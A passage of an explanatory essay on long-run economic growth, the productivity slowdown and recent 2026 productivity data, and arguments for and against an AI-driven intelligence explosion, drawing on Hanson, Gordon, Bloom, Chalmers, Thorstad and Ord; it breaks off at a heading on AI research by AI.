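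We probably can't choose between the two accounts using data from before 1500. The last two centuries count against both in their simplest forms. Growth rose too suddenly for Roodman's curve and has since been too slow for it, and Hanson's preferred modes also predict faster growth than the world has had since 2000. A few irregular periods, with no fixed growth rate within each and no fixed ratio between their rates, would fit better than either account but would predict much less.

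### What each reading implies about the future

In single-curve models of history, growth accelerates because a larger economy grows faster. These models predict that growth will speed up again without any special event, which would make the slow decades since the 1960s a temporary departure from the trend. The prediction depends on this feedback from size to growth, which the demographic transition has weakened.

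Separate regimes imply that the growth rate stays roughly constant until something new happens. Two earlier jumps show that jumps are possible, but not that a third is coming. Hanson suggests two possible reasons to expect one. A new mode may be unable to start until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. If either is right, growth itself would bring the next jump closer, and the two readings would differ less than they seem to.

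Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that it matters less than one might think whether growth accelerated continuously or came in a series of modes. His best guess is that the past fits continuous acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. If growth instead came in modes, Hanson's extrapolation would still imply a dramatic acceleration this century. Karnofsky admits that there is no strong reason for modes to follow a regular pattern, and that the case for explosive growth would then be somewhat weaker. He is right that neither reading rules out another jump, but a history that only leaves room for a jump is much weaker evidence than a pattern that gives reason to expect one. Garfinkel concludes from the same uncertainty that there is less reason to expect an explosion. A commenter in *Hyperbolic growth* suggests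 that growth may already have peaked, since the world economy grew about 6% a year in 1965 and only about 3.5% three doublings later.

Roodman notes that Hanson's modes, like the curve, would end in a singularity if they continued through a cascade of revolutions. Suppose each mode lasts nine doublings and is 150 times faster than the last. The industrial mode would last 57 years at its full speed, the next about four and a half months, the one after that 22 hours, and the next nine minutes. The infinitely many modes after industry would together last less than five months. Hanson considers only one more mode, however, and expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of its arrival.

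If his account is right, the next mode should first appear as a small sector that already grows at the new speed, before it changes the growth of the whole economy. He suggests that science may have been such a sector for industry. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. In 2000 his candidate for the next mode was computer hardware, which had doubled every year or two for decades.

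In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), written the same week he first announced growth modes, Hanson used a model of saving and investment to work out what a technology must do to make the whole economy grow very fast. He concluded that it must greatly raise the return on the worst investment that anyone still makes, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Cheaper computers, for instance, do little for a business that is short of trained staff. He doubted that any single technology could improve so much quickly, and thought all new technologies together might take a century and a half. Four days later, extrapolating from past modes, he said that the economy might change over to a new growth mode within about fifty years.

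## Whether progress has slowed since the early twentieth century

Hanson and Roodman fitted their models to the whole world economy, where some of the growth comes from poorer countries catching up. Growth at the technological frontier is a better guide to the pace of new technology. The United States has long been at or near the frontier. Roodman reports that US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a rate that doubles it about every 41 years.

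This steadiness is hard to reconcile with any law of acceleration. A growth rate that started at 1% in 1820 and doubled only once a century would have reached 4% by 2020, and Kurzweil thinks the pace of change doubles much faster, every ten years. Americans are almost 30 times richer than they were in 1820, but the growth rate shows no lasting rise. It may even have peaked. The economist Robert Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, puts average growth in income per person between 1891 and 2007 at 2.0% a year, which suggests growth was somewhat slower before and after.

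### Gordon's case for a special century

Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed life more than anything since. In 1870 most American homes had no running water or electric light, and people travelled no faster than a steam train. A century later almost every home had both, along with a telephone and a television, and people crossed the Atlantic by jet. Many of these changes could happen only once. After a city replaces its wells with clean piped water, any later improvement to the pipes will save far fewer lives.

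In its review of the book, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that inventions since 1940 can seem less monumental because many of them built directly on earlier ones, as air travel did on the internal combustion engine. This part of the case is weak, because an invention can depend on an older one and still matter more. The computer depends on electricity, and the car engine depended on a long history of metalworking.

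The productivity figures are better evidence. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It rises when people invent better methods, but also when employers buy more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to isolate the effect of better methods. If output grows by 3%, and extra labour and equipment account for 2 percentage points of that, the remaining 1 point is growth in TFP.

The table's figures for output per hour come from Gordon's article in Finance & Development (2016), the International Monetary Fund's magazine. The TFP figures are also his, as quoted on the blog Daily Quiddity (2016).

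| US measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1890–1920 | 1.5% |
| Output per hour | 1920–1970 | 2.82% |
| Output per hour | 1970–2014 | 1.62% |
| TFP | 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| TFP | 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| TFP | 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| TFP | 2004–2014 | 0.4% |

By the rule of 70, total factor productivity would double in 37 years at its 1920–1970 growth rate, but in 175 years at its 2004–2014 rate.

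Output per hour grew more slowly between 1890 and 1920 than it has since 1970, although electric light, the telephone and the car already existed. Such inventions took decades to affect productivity statistics. A timeline by Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed (2026), puts commercial electric lighting in 1879 but the transformation of factories in the 1920s, when each machine got its own electric motor. Before then, factories had often replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Someone using Gordon's method in 1920 might therefore have underestimated electricity.

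Gordon answers that the gains from computers have already come, in the faster growth of 1994 to 2004. He says that most of the economy benefited once from the internet and has changed its methods little since, and that output per hour grew by only 0.5% a year in the six years to 2015. ITIF (2012), a Washington think tank that favours technology and innovation, had objected to an earlier version of his argument, in which growth was falling in steps towards a long-run rate of 0.2% a year. It argued that the strong growth from 1996 to 2004 does not fit a steady decline. ITIF is right about that, but the revival lasted only about a decade, and even then TFP grew little more than half as fast as it had from 1920 to 1970.

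Slow economic growth also has causes other than slow invention. Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, reports that US growth fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–2016, and that weaker productivity explains only half of the fall. In 2014 he forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.3% a year and output per person by 0.9% over the 25 to 40 years after 2007. Gordon (2015) took AI into account but expected its effect to be ordinary, with robots, 3-D printing and AI delivering productivity growth of slightly more than 1%.

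### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb examine how much research it takes to sustain progress. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology, or of the whole economy, divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, which also converts spending on laboratories and equipment into an equivalent number of researchers.

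The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35% a year. The rate stayed fairly steady for decades, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to sustain it as in 1971. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by almost 7% a year. For the US economy as a whole, the number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. They also found that research productivity fell in crop breeding and medicine.

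The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* reports that the blogger Scott Alexander objected to the definition. If growth since 1930 had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, the US economy would now be growing by 50% a year and the average income would be $50 million. Nobody should have expected that, so Alexander thinks it is normal for an exponentially growing number of researchers to produce steady progress. The Roots of Progress adds that, as far as anyone knows, research productivity was already falling in the early twentieth century, when growth was fastest, so its fall can't by itself explain why growth later slowed.

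Both points seem right, but neither supports the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil assumes that better tools make the next improvement easier. In chips, where the tools improved faster than almost anywhere else, steady progress still took more and more people. Researchers solve the easier problems first. Doctors in the 1860s could save many lives by washing their hands, but the makers of a modern vaccine have to read genomes and package genetic material in tiny droplets of fat.

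### Jones's equation for ideas

Charles Jones had already put this into an equation in the 1990s. In the notation he uses in more recent work, it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is the stock of ideas, measured by the productivity they make possible, and dA/dt is the amount added to it per year. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of new ideas if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, because some researchers make the same discoveries. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows.

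Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth rate = δ · L^λ / A^β

If β is zero, the denominator is always 1, and the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers. A constant number of researchers then produces steady exponential growth, and a growing number makes growth accelerate. Kremer's model assumes that β is zero and λ is 1, and it counts everyone as a potential inventor.

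If β is above zero, every advance in *A* makes the fraction smaller, so the growth rate falls unless the top grows too. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate *n* and ideas grow at a rate *g*. The top of the fraction then grows at λn and the bottom at βg. Growth is steady only when these are equal, which gives

g = λn / β

With λ at 1, β at 3 and the number of researchers growing by 4% a year, ideas grow by 1.33% a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, discoveries continue, but the growth rate of ideas halves in 25 years and falls to a third of its starting value in 50. A one-off doubling of the number of researchers doubles the growth rate at first, but the rate drifts back down as the extra researchers use up the easier discoveries.

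The findings of Bloom and colleagues give a rough value for β. If λ is 1, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of ideas. In the US economy, productivity grew by about 1.6% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%, so β is about 3. For chips, the figures are 35% and almost 7%, so β is only about 0.2. A given amount of progress therefore makes new ideas harder to find by much less in chips than in the economy as a whole. The chip industry needs so many more researchers than it once did because it progresses so fast.

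This equation underlies the semi-endogenous models that Davidson prefers, in which growth eventually slows if the population stops growing. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones attributed about 80% of recent American growth to rising education and a rising share of people in research, neither of which can rise without limit. If machines could do research, *L* would no longer depend on births, so growth could continue without a growing population.

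### Disruptive papers and patents

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in progress by analysing citation patterns across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that later authors cite a discovery alone if it replaces older work, but cite both if it only extends that work.

The CD index gives each later paper a score of +1 if it cites the new work but none of the new work's sources, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the sources. The index is the average of these scores five years after publication. If six later papers cite only the new work, two cite both and two cite only the sources, the index is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. The average index for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, and the average index for patents fell by roughly 80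 to 90% between 1980 and 2010.

However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same. Average disruptiveness fell because researchers published far more work that wasn't disruptive. That fits the findings of Bloom and colleagues quite well, since a much larger research workforce seems to produce about as many breakthroughs as before.

Part of the fall comes from missing data. If a database lists no sources for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing both it and its sources, so once cited, it gets the maximum score of 1. Databases often lack the reference lists of older papers, so many papers from the early decades wrongly get this score. Holst and colleagues identified the problem in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) and attribute the reported decline to it. Park and colleagues replied that a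 smaller decline remains when they exclude papers with no recorded sources.

The patent data have a similar gap. They start in 1976, so a patent from 1980 may seem to have few predecessors because most are too old to be included. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2024) found that correcting for this removes much of the measured decline for patents. Reference lists have also grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to share a source with the work it cites, which lowers the index even if science has not changed. Some of the decline may be real, but the 90% figure is unreliable, and the argument for a slowdown is stronger without it.

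### How fast new technologies spread

People who believe progress is accelerating often cite how quickly new technologies are adopted. The telephone took decades to reach most American homes, while the smartphone took a few years. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using AI tools by late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers and the internet spread more slowly at a comparable stage.

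ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating* gives examples of older technologies that spread just as fast. Radio went from 10% of American households in 1925 to 68% ten years later, and television reached half of homes within eight years of going on sale. The number of registered motor vehicles rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926. By contrast, home robots and consumer 3-D printers were in far fewer than half of American homes a decade after their launch. Lists of successes or failures prove little, however, and the early twentieth century also had many gadgets that are now forgotten.

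Comparisons with the telephone also mislead because most households were too poor to afford one when it was new. A radio was a major purchase too, and electricity required wiring the house. Chatbots have spread fast largely because they need only an account and a phone or computer that the user already owns.

Broader studies do find faster adoption. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach countries around the world after their invention. The average was 45 years, and newer technologies generally arrived sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap in adoption delays between rich and poor countries had narrowed, but the gap in how intensively people used each technology had widened. A technology can therefore reach a country quickly and still change little of what most people do there. Faster adoption is evidence that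 inventions spread more quickly, but it doesn't measure how quickly they improve productivity.

### What the statistics miss

Another reply to Gordon is that progress has continued but the statistics don't record it. GDP values things at the price people pay, and many digital services are free. In the Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI*, Tim Worstall recalls asking Facebook how many people worked on free calls for its messaging services, which now have some four billion users, and being told "a couple of hundred engineers". He says their hours count as work but the calls don't count as output, so a great improvement in telecommunications appears as a fall in productivity. Facebook's advertising income does count towards GDP, but it doesn't measure what the calls are worth to the people who make them.

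Noah Smith's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, on Noahpinion, cites studies that find large gains to consumers from online shopping and good home internet. It also cites the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet's effect on the economy would be no greater than the fax machine's. Krugman made this prediction in the middle of the productivity revival of 1994 to 2004.

Undercounting must have got worse to explain a slowdown, but Gordon thinks it was worse before 1970. American price statistics left out cars until 1936 and so missed the years when they became cheap. GDP also excluded the value of the lives that clean water and antibiotics saved. He writes that statisticians have since become much better at adjusting prices for quality, including that of computers.

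The economist Chad Syverson tested the undercounting argument in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). If productivity growth had not slowed after 2004, he calculated, US output would have been about $3 trillion a year higher by 2015. Published estimates of the uncounted value of the internet were far smaller. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and it did not slow more in countries that used digital technology heavily. Free services surely make people better off than GDP suggests, but they probably don't account for most of the slowdown.

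A better defence of acceleration is that it happens in particular technologies but is hidden in the economy-wide average. An analysis in a Cato Institute volume on the growth slowdown finds that industries producing information technology accounted for most TFP growth after the early 1970s, although they made up only 2.5% of output. If productivity in a sector that size rises by 20% a year, it adds only half a percentage point to growth in the whole economy. The sector's share of the economy doesn't necessarily grow, either, because its products keep getting cheaper and people spend the savings on housing, health care and other things whose productivity grows slowly.

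Fast progress in chips is therefore compatible with slow progress in the economy. Chip progress was not necessarily accelerating, since Moore's law describes exponential growth at a roughly constant rate. Faster chips also bring less than proportional benefits. ITIF notes that a computer twice as fast is better but not twice as valuable, because it mostly does the same things sooner.

### Productivity up to 2026

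American productivity growth has picked up again. The table takes its long-run figures from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), its preliminary results for the third quarter of 2026 from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and its revised figures for 2024 and 2025 from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). All the figures cover businesses outside farming.

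| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Headlines in November 2026 gave a higher number, 3.6%, which is one quarter's growth converted to an annual rate. Quarterly figures are erratic. At the same time, BLS revised the previous quarter's figure from 1.4% to 2.1%.

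Gordon's 2014 forecast of 1.3% annual productivity growth now looks too low, since growth has averaged about 1.75% a year across the two periods since 2007. The comparison is slightly unfair, because he was forecasting the total economy, including government, where measured productivity usually grows more slowly. His forecast also still has years to run.

Most economists who have examined the pickup in productivity growth don't attribute much of it to AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far and find that most of the rise began before generative AI spread, but they expect large and lasting effects later. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* also doubts that new technology explains the rise, partly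 because of how the gains are distributed across sectors. Productivity growth was faster in 2024 than in 2025 or the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though AI use kept increasing, but a few years of data are weak evidence.

Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, is a little more positive. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity, though the signs are small and debatable. He sees a clearer effect on spending. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that data-centre construction and the related rise in share prices have together raised US GDP by about 0.6%. This increase comes from extra demand, which could disappear if share prices fell, and doesn't mean that workers with AI produce more per hour.

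The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data through the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% chance that the economy is in a high-growth period based on output per hour, but only 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how efficiently the economy uses labor and capital together. Workers seem to be producing more mainly because businesses have bought them more equipment and software, not because of greater efficiency.

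The signals were also mixed in the 1990s. When the economists at the San Francisco Fed gave the model only the data up to 1997, output per hour again looked more promising than TFP, and a boom was in fact under way. They take this as a reason for cautious optimism, but it is only one case, and they don't show how often the same pattern has appeared without a boom.

Even if AI had caused the entire rise from 1.5% to 2.2%, growth would not yet be unusually fast. A rate of 2.2% is close to the American average since 1947 and lower than Gordon's figure for 1920 to 1970. At that rate, output per hour would double in about 32 years, instead of 47 at 1.5%.

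## The singularity and the intelligence explosion

Most people who predict a singularity expect a feedback loop in which machines do the research that produces better machines. They don't extrapolate from productivity figures, which show no sign of a singularity so far. People also use "the singularity" to mean other things.

### What people mean by "singularity"

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological change comes from Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. In Ulam's account, the remark concerned technology in general, not intelligent machines.

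In 1965, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

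The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity", mainly through his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He saw the singularity as a limit to prediction because people can't foresee what much greater minds will do, just as a novelist can't write a convincing character far more intelligent than the novelist. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

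Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period of very steep but continuous change, in which nothing on his curve becomes infinite. He chose 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes a 2003 exchange in which Kurzweil considered a true mathematical singularity unlikely because it is hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

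In 2007, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools. Kurzweil's school holds that change accelerates along smooth curves, so forecasters can say roughly when new technologies will arrive. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict what will happen after superhuman minds arrive. Good's school, which includes Yudkowsky, holds that intelligence will be used to create greater intelligence, in a sudden feedback loop. Yudkowsky argued that the moderate versions support each other but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 is predicting what happens after superhuman AI, which Vinge thought impossible. They also assume that superhuman designers would improve chips no faster than human engineers do, which contradicts Good.

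Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that exponential growth has no singular point because its doubling time never changes. A literal singularity would need the doubling time to shrink to zero. Felten saw no reason to expect that, since almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population had done so, with its growth rate rising from about 0.001% to 1% a year. He didn't expect growth to become infinite, but thought most people would call a very large rise in the growth rate a singularity.

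People still confuse the different senses of "singularity". In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we are now in the singularity", but he also said that the transition was a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. Both statements can be true if "singularity" has Kurzweil's meaning, but they contradict each other if it has the mathematical one.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

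The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's few sentences into an explicit argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In slightly simplified form, it has four premises:

1. People will build AI that is about as intelligent as humans.
2. That AI will be able to help build AI more intelligent than itself.
3. Each improvement will make a comparable further improvement possible, so the gains won't fade.
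4. No obstacle, such as a disaster, a physical limit or a decision to stop, will end the process early.

If all four are true, machines will eventually surpass us by as much as we surpass mice. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for the later steps, so one can accept his argument and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen within months. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2017, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, 21% put the chance at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely.

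Chalmers argues that human-level AI is possible because the brain, if it is a physical machine, does things that engineers can in principle reproduce, and because evolution has already produced human intelligence without foresight. Today the more serious doubts concern methods. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on training AI on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance may level off where answers can't be checked. AI could then far exceed people at proofs and programming while remaining worse than them at deciding which questions are worth a year's work.

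However, an explosion might not require human-level AI in every field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into AI research. This makes the premise easier to satisfy but weakens the conclusion, because a system brilliant at AI research and mediocre elsewhere is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense. It might still become ultraintelligent, for instance by discovering how to learn new skills from very few examples.

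Good assumed that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Chalmers supports this assumption by arguing that people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as a training process they can rerun with more computing power. But one machine as good as one researcher would change little, because thousands of researchers already work on the most advanced AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary of a September 2026 paper with 22 authors, argues that companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

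Those millions would need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. If most ideas are worthless until tested, producing a thousand times as many without adding chips would mainly leave more ideas waiting to be tested. AI researchers might reduce the computing power needed per idea by designing better experiments or using smaller models. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried in 2025 to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for extra experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

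Partial automation might produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each accounting for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half. Progress then stalls until something improves the other process.

### Do the returns fade?

The argument depends mostly on the premise that gains won't diminish. Chalmers supports this premise by observing that small differences in ability between people, such as the difference between Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what they can design. But this compares people at one moment, so it doesn't show that the twentieth improvement to an AI system will be as easy as the first.

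The philosopher David Thorstad attacks this premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained acceleration is rare, so anyone who predicts it for machine intelligence needs strong evidence. He then argues that the evidence points the other way. Good ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed for computer chips and other fields, and a process with many parts tends to slow to the speed of its slowest part. He also argues that exponentially more computing power has often brought only roughly linear improvement, as in chess programs and weather forecasts. In his view, neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defended a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), gives enough evidence to overcome these objections.

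Ord's discussion of measurement weakens Thorstad's point about chess. Researchers usually measure chess programs by their Elo rating, which is a logarithm of playing strength. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and nothing about chess makes either scale more correct. This objection is weaker for weather forecasts, because the number of days ahead that a forecast remains useful is a natural measure, and it has risen slowly.

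Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate in calendar time if the capacity to do research grows faster than the work each improvement requires. Human research capacity rarely grows that fast because better technology doesn't directly produce more human researchers, but better AI can produce more AI researchers.

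Jones's equation for ideas makes the comparison exact. In the equation, the amount of progress per year is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where λ is reduced by duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. Let *C* be the computing power available for research. If AI does all the research, the research workforce is

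L = C · A

Twice the efficiency gives twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Ord takes this version from recent work by Davidson and colleagues. He holds *C* fixed because he assumes that software improves much faster than companies can add chips. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the extra workforce outweighs the extra difficulty, and growth speeds up. In continuous time, *A* then becomes infinite at a finite date, by the same mathematics that gave the doomsday formula for population.

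With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, for example, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 41%. With β at 1 the growth rate stays the same, and with β at 2 it halves. Estimates of β for human research span this range. The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a β of about 0.2 for chips, which would make the exponent on *A* equal to 1.8 and the growth singular. For the whole American economy they imply a β of about 3, which would make the exponent −1, and progress would keep slowing. Whether returns fade therefore depends on whether AI software is more like chips or more like the economy as a whole.

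Even if this model produced an explosion, it would not be quite the one Good described. Ord points out that *A* measures efficiency, so the model describes a rapidly growing number of AI researchers who never become more intelligent. He regards it as a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But the model also omits the need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly the largest training runs. If that continues, better software will eventually do little to raise capabilities unless companies also keep adding chips.

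### Faster than exponential, but not singular

Economists usually model feedback by raising *A* to a constant power, as in the doomsday equation, and then all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a result of the formula. A different one,

dA/dt = A · log A

gives growth that is faster than any exponential and still never reaches infinity. It could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from each other. Kurzweil suggested the same formula in 2003.

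The table compares three kinds of growth. Each starts at 2 and reaches 4 after one year.

| Year | Proportional to A | Proportional to A · log A | Proportional to A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | – |

In the middle column, the number is squared every year. The doubling time keeps shrinking, from 1 year to 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 and so on, but too slowly for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time. In the last column, as in the doomsday formula, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

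Ord's general test for a singularity is to add up the time a quantity takes for each small step on the way to infinity. If the total is finite, there is a singularity. The test depends on the whole curve, so a few years of data can't show whether there is one. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be accelerating. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, the measure would still be finite at every date.

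Whether progress appears to become infinite also depends on what is measured. Suppose an AI system fails at one task in a hundred, then one in a thousand, and finally never. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 and then to infinity, although reliability has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks a widely used measure of AI progress, the "time horizon" reported by the research organisation METR, behaves somewhat like this. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. It could in theory become infinite for a system that was perfectly reliable on METR's kinds of task but still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from experience.

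### Why the generation time has to shrink

Improvement is continuous in the equations so far, but companies build AI in rounds. Each system helps to design its successor, which the company must train and test before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much AI improves in each round.

Suppose each round adds the square of the current level, *A*. Starting from 2, the level goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. In continuous time the same rule, with *A* growing by A² a year, would reach infinity after six months. If each round takes a year, however, the level is finite after any number of years, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but there is no singularity because the generation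 time stays at one year.

Ord proves that such a process can reach a singularity only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the level grows without limit. The size of the improvement in each generation hardly matters. Adding just 1 to the level each time produces a singularity if the generations get short quickly enough, and no amount of improvement per generation will produce one if they don't.

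Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic example in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research that makes this happen. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After four years, infinitely many doublings have taken place. Solomonoff's example assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the last, although engineers have needed more and more research to keep chips improving. It also assumes that only thinking takes time, but factories have to make the chips, and a new manufacturing method can take many years.

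The next table shows what happens if rounds stop getting shorter once they reach a certain length.

| Shortest possible round | Computer speed after 4 years | After 5 years | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | – | – |
| One month | 64 times the start | 262,144 times | 4,096-fold a year |
| Six months | 16 times the start | 64 times | fourfold a year |

If doubling times cannot fall below some minimum, growth becomes exponential and there is no singularity. The minimum also sets the rate of that growth. The gap between the outcomes of a one-month minimum and a six-month minimum soon becomes far larger than the differences economists normally debate.

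Real feedback loops vary greatly in length. According to Ord, redesigning the software around a fixed model can take seconds, improving how a model is trained takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out quickly. Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero.

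If he is right, growth during an explosion would at first be exponential, at the speed of human research. It would accelerate as AI took over and the rounds got shorter, become exponential again, but faster, once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off as AI approached some limit to its abilities. Only the acceleration in the middle would look like the approach to a singularity, and it would end well before reaching one. This seems the most plausible form an explosion could take, though the mathematics doesn't determine how long any phase would last.

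### Limits and decisions to stop

Every real process has limits, so the premise that nothing will end this one early needs qualification. It is more useful to ask how far AI could improve before reaching a limit. Ord lists possible limits on intelligence itself, on chips, on neural networks as a method, and on training data. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that none of these limits need be anywhere near human ability. But an explosion could also stall early because of some weakness in the system that started it, so we can't assume it would continue until it produced a perfect mind.

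People might also stop an intelligence explosion. Chalmers allows for this by assuming at each step of his argument that there are no "defeaters", which include a choice not to build the next system. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. GovAI summarises a paper in which 22 researchers propose that governments limit how fast AI capabilities grow and be able to shut down dangerous experiments. The researchers also propose international agreements to pace progress, because a company or country that slowed down alone might fall behind its rivals.

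A process that stops far short of a singularity could still be dangerous. Ord gives the example of research that runs ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve. Society would then have one year to adjust to what would otherwise be a decade of progress.

### AI research by AI in 2026

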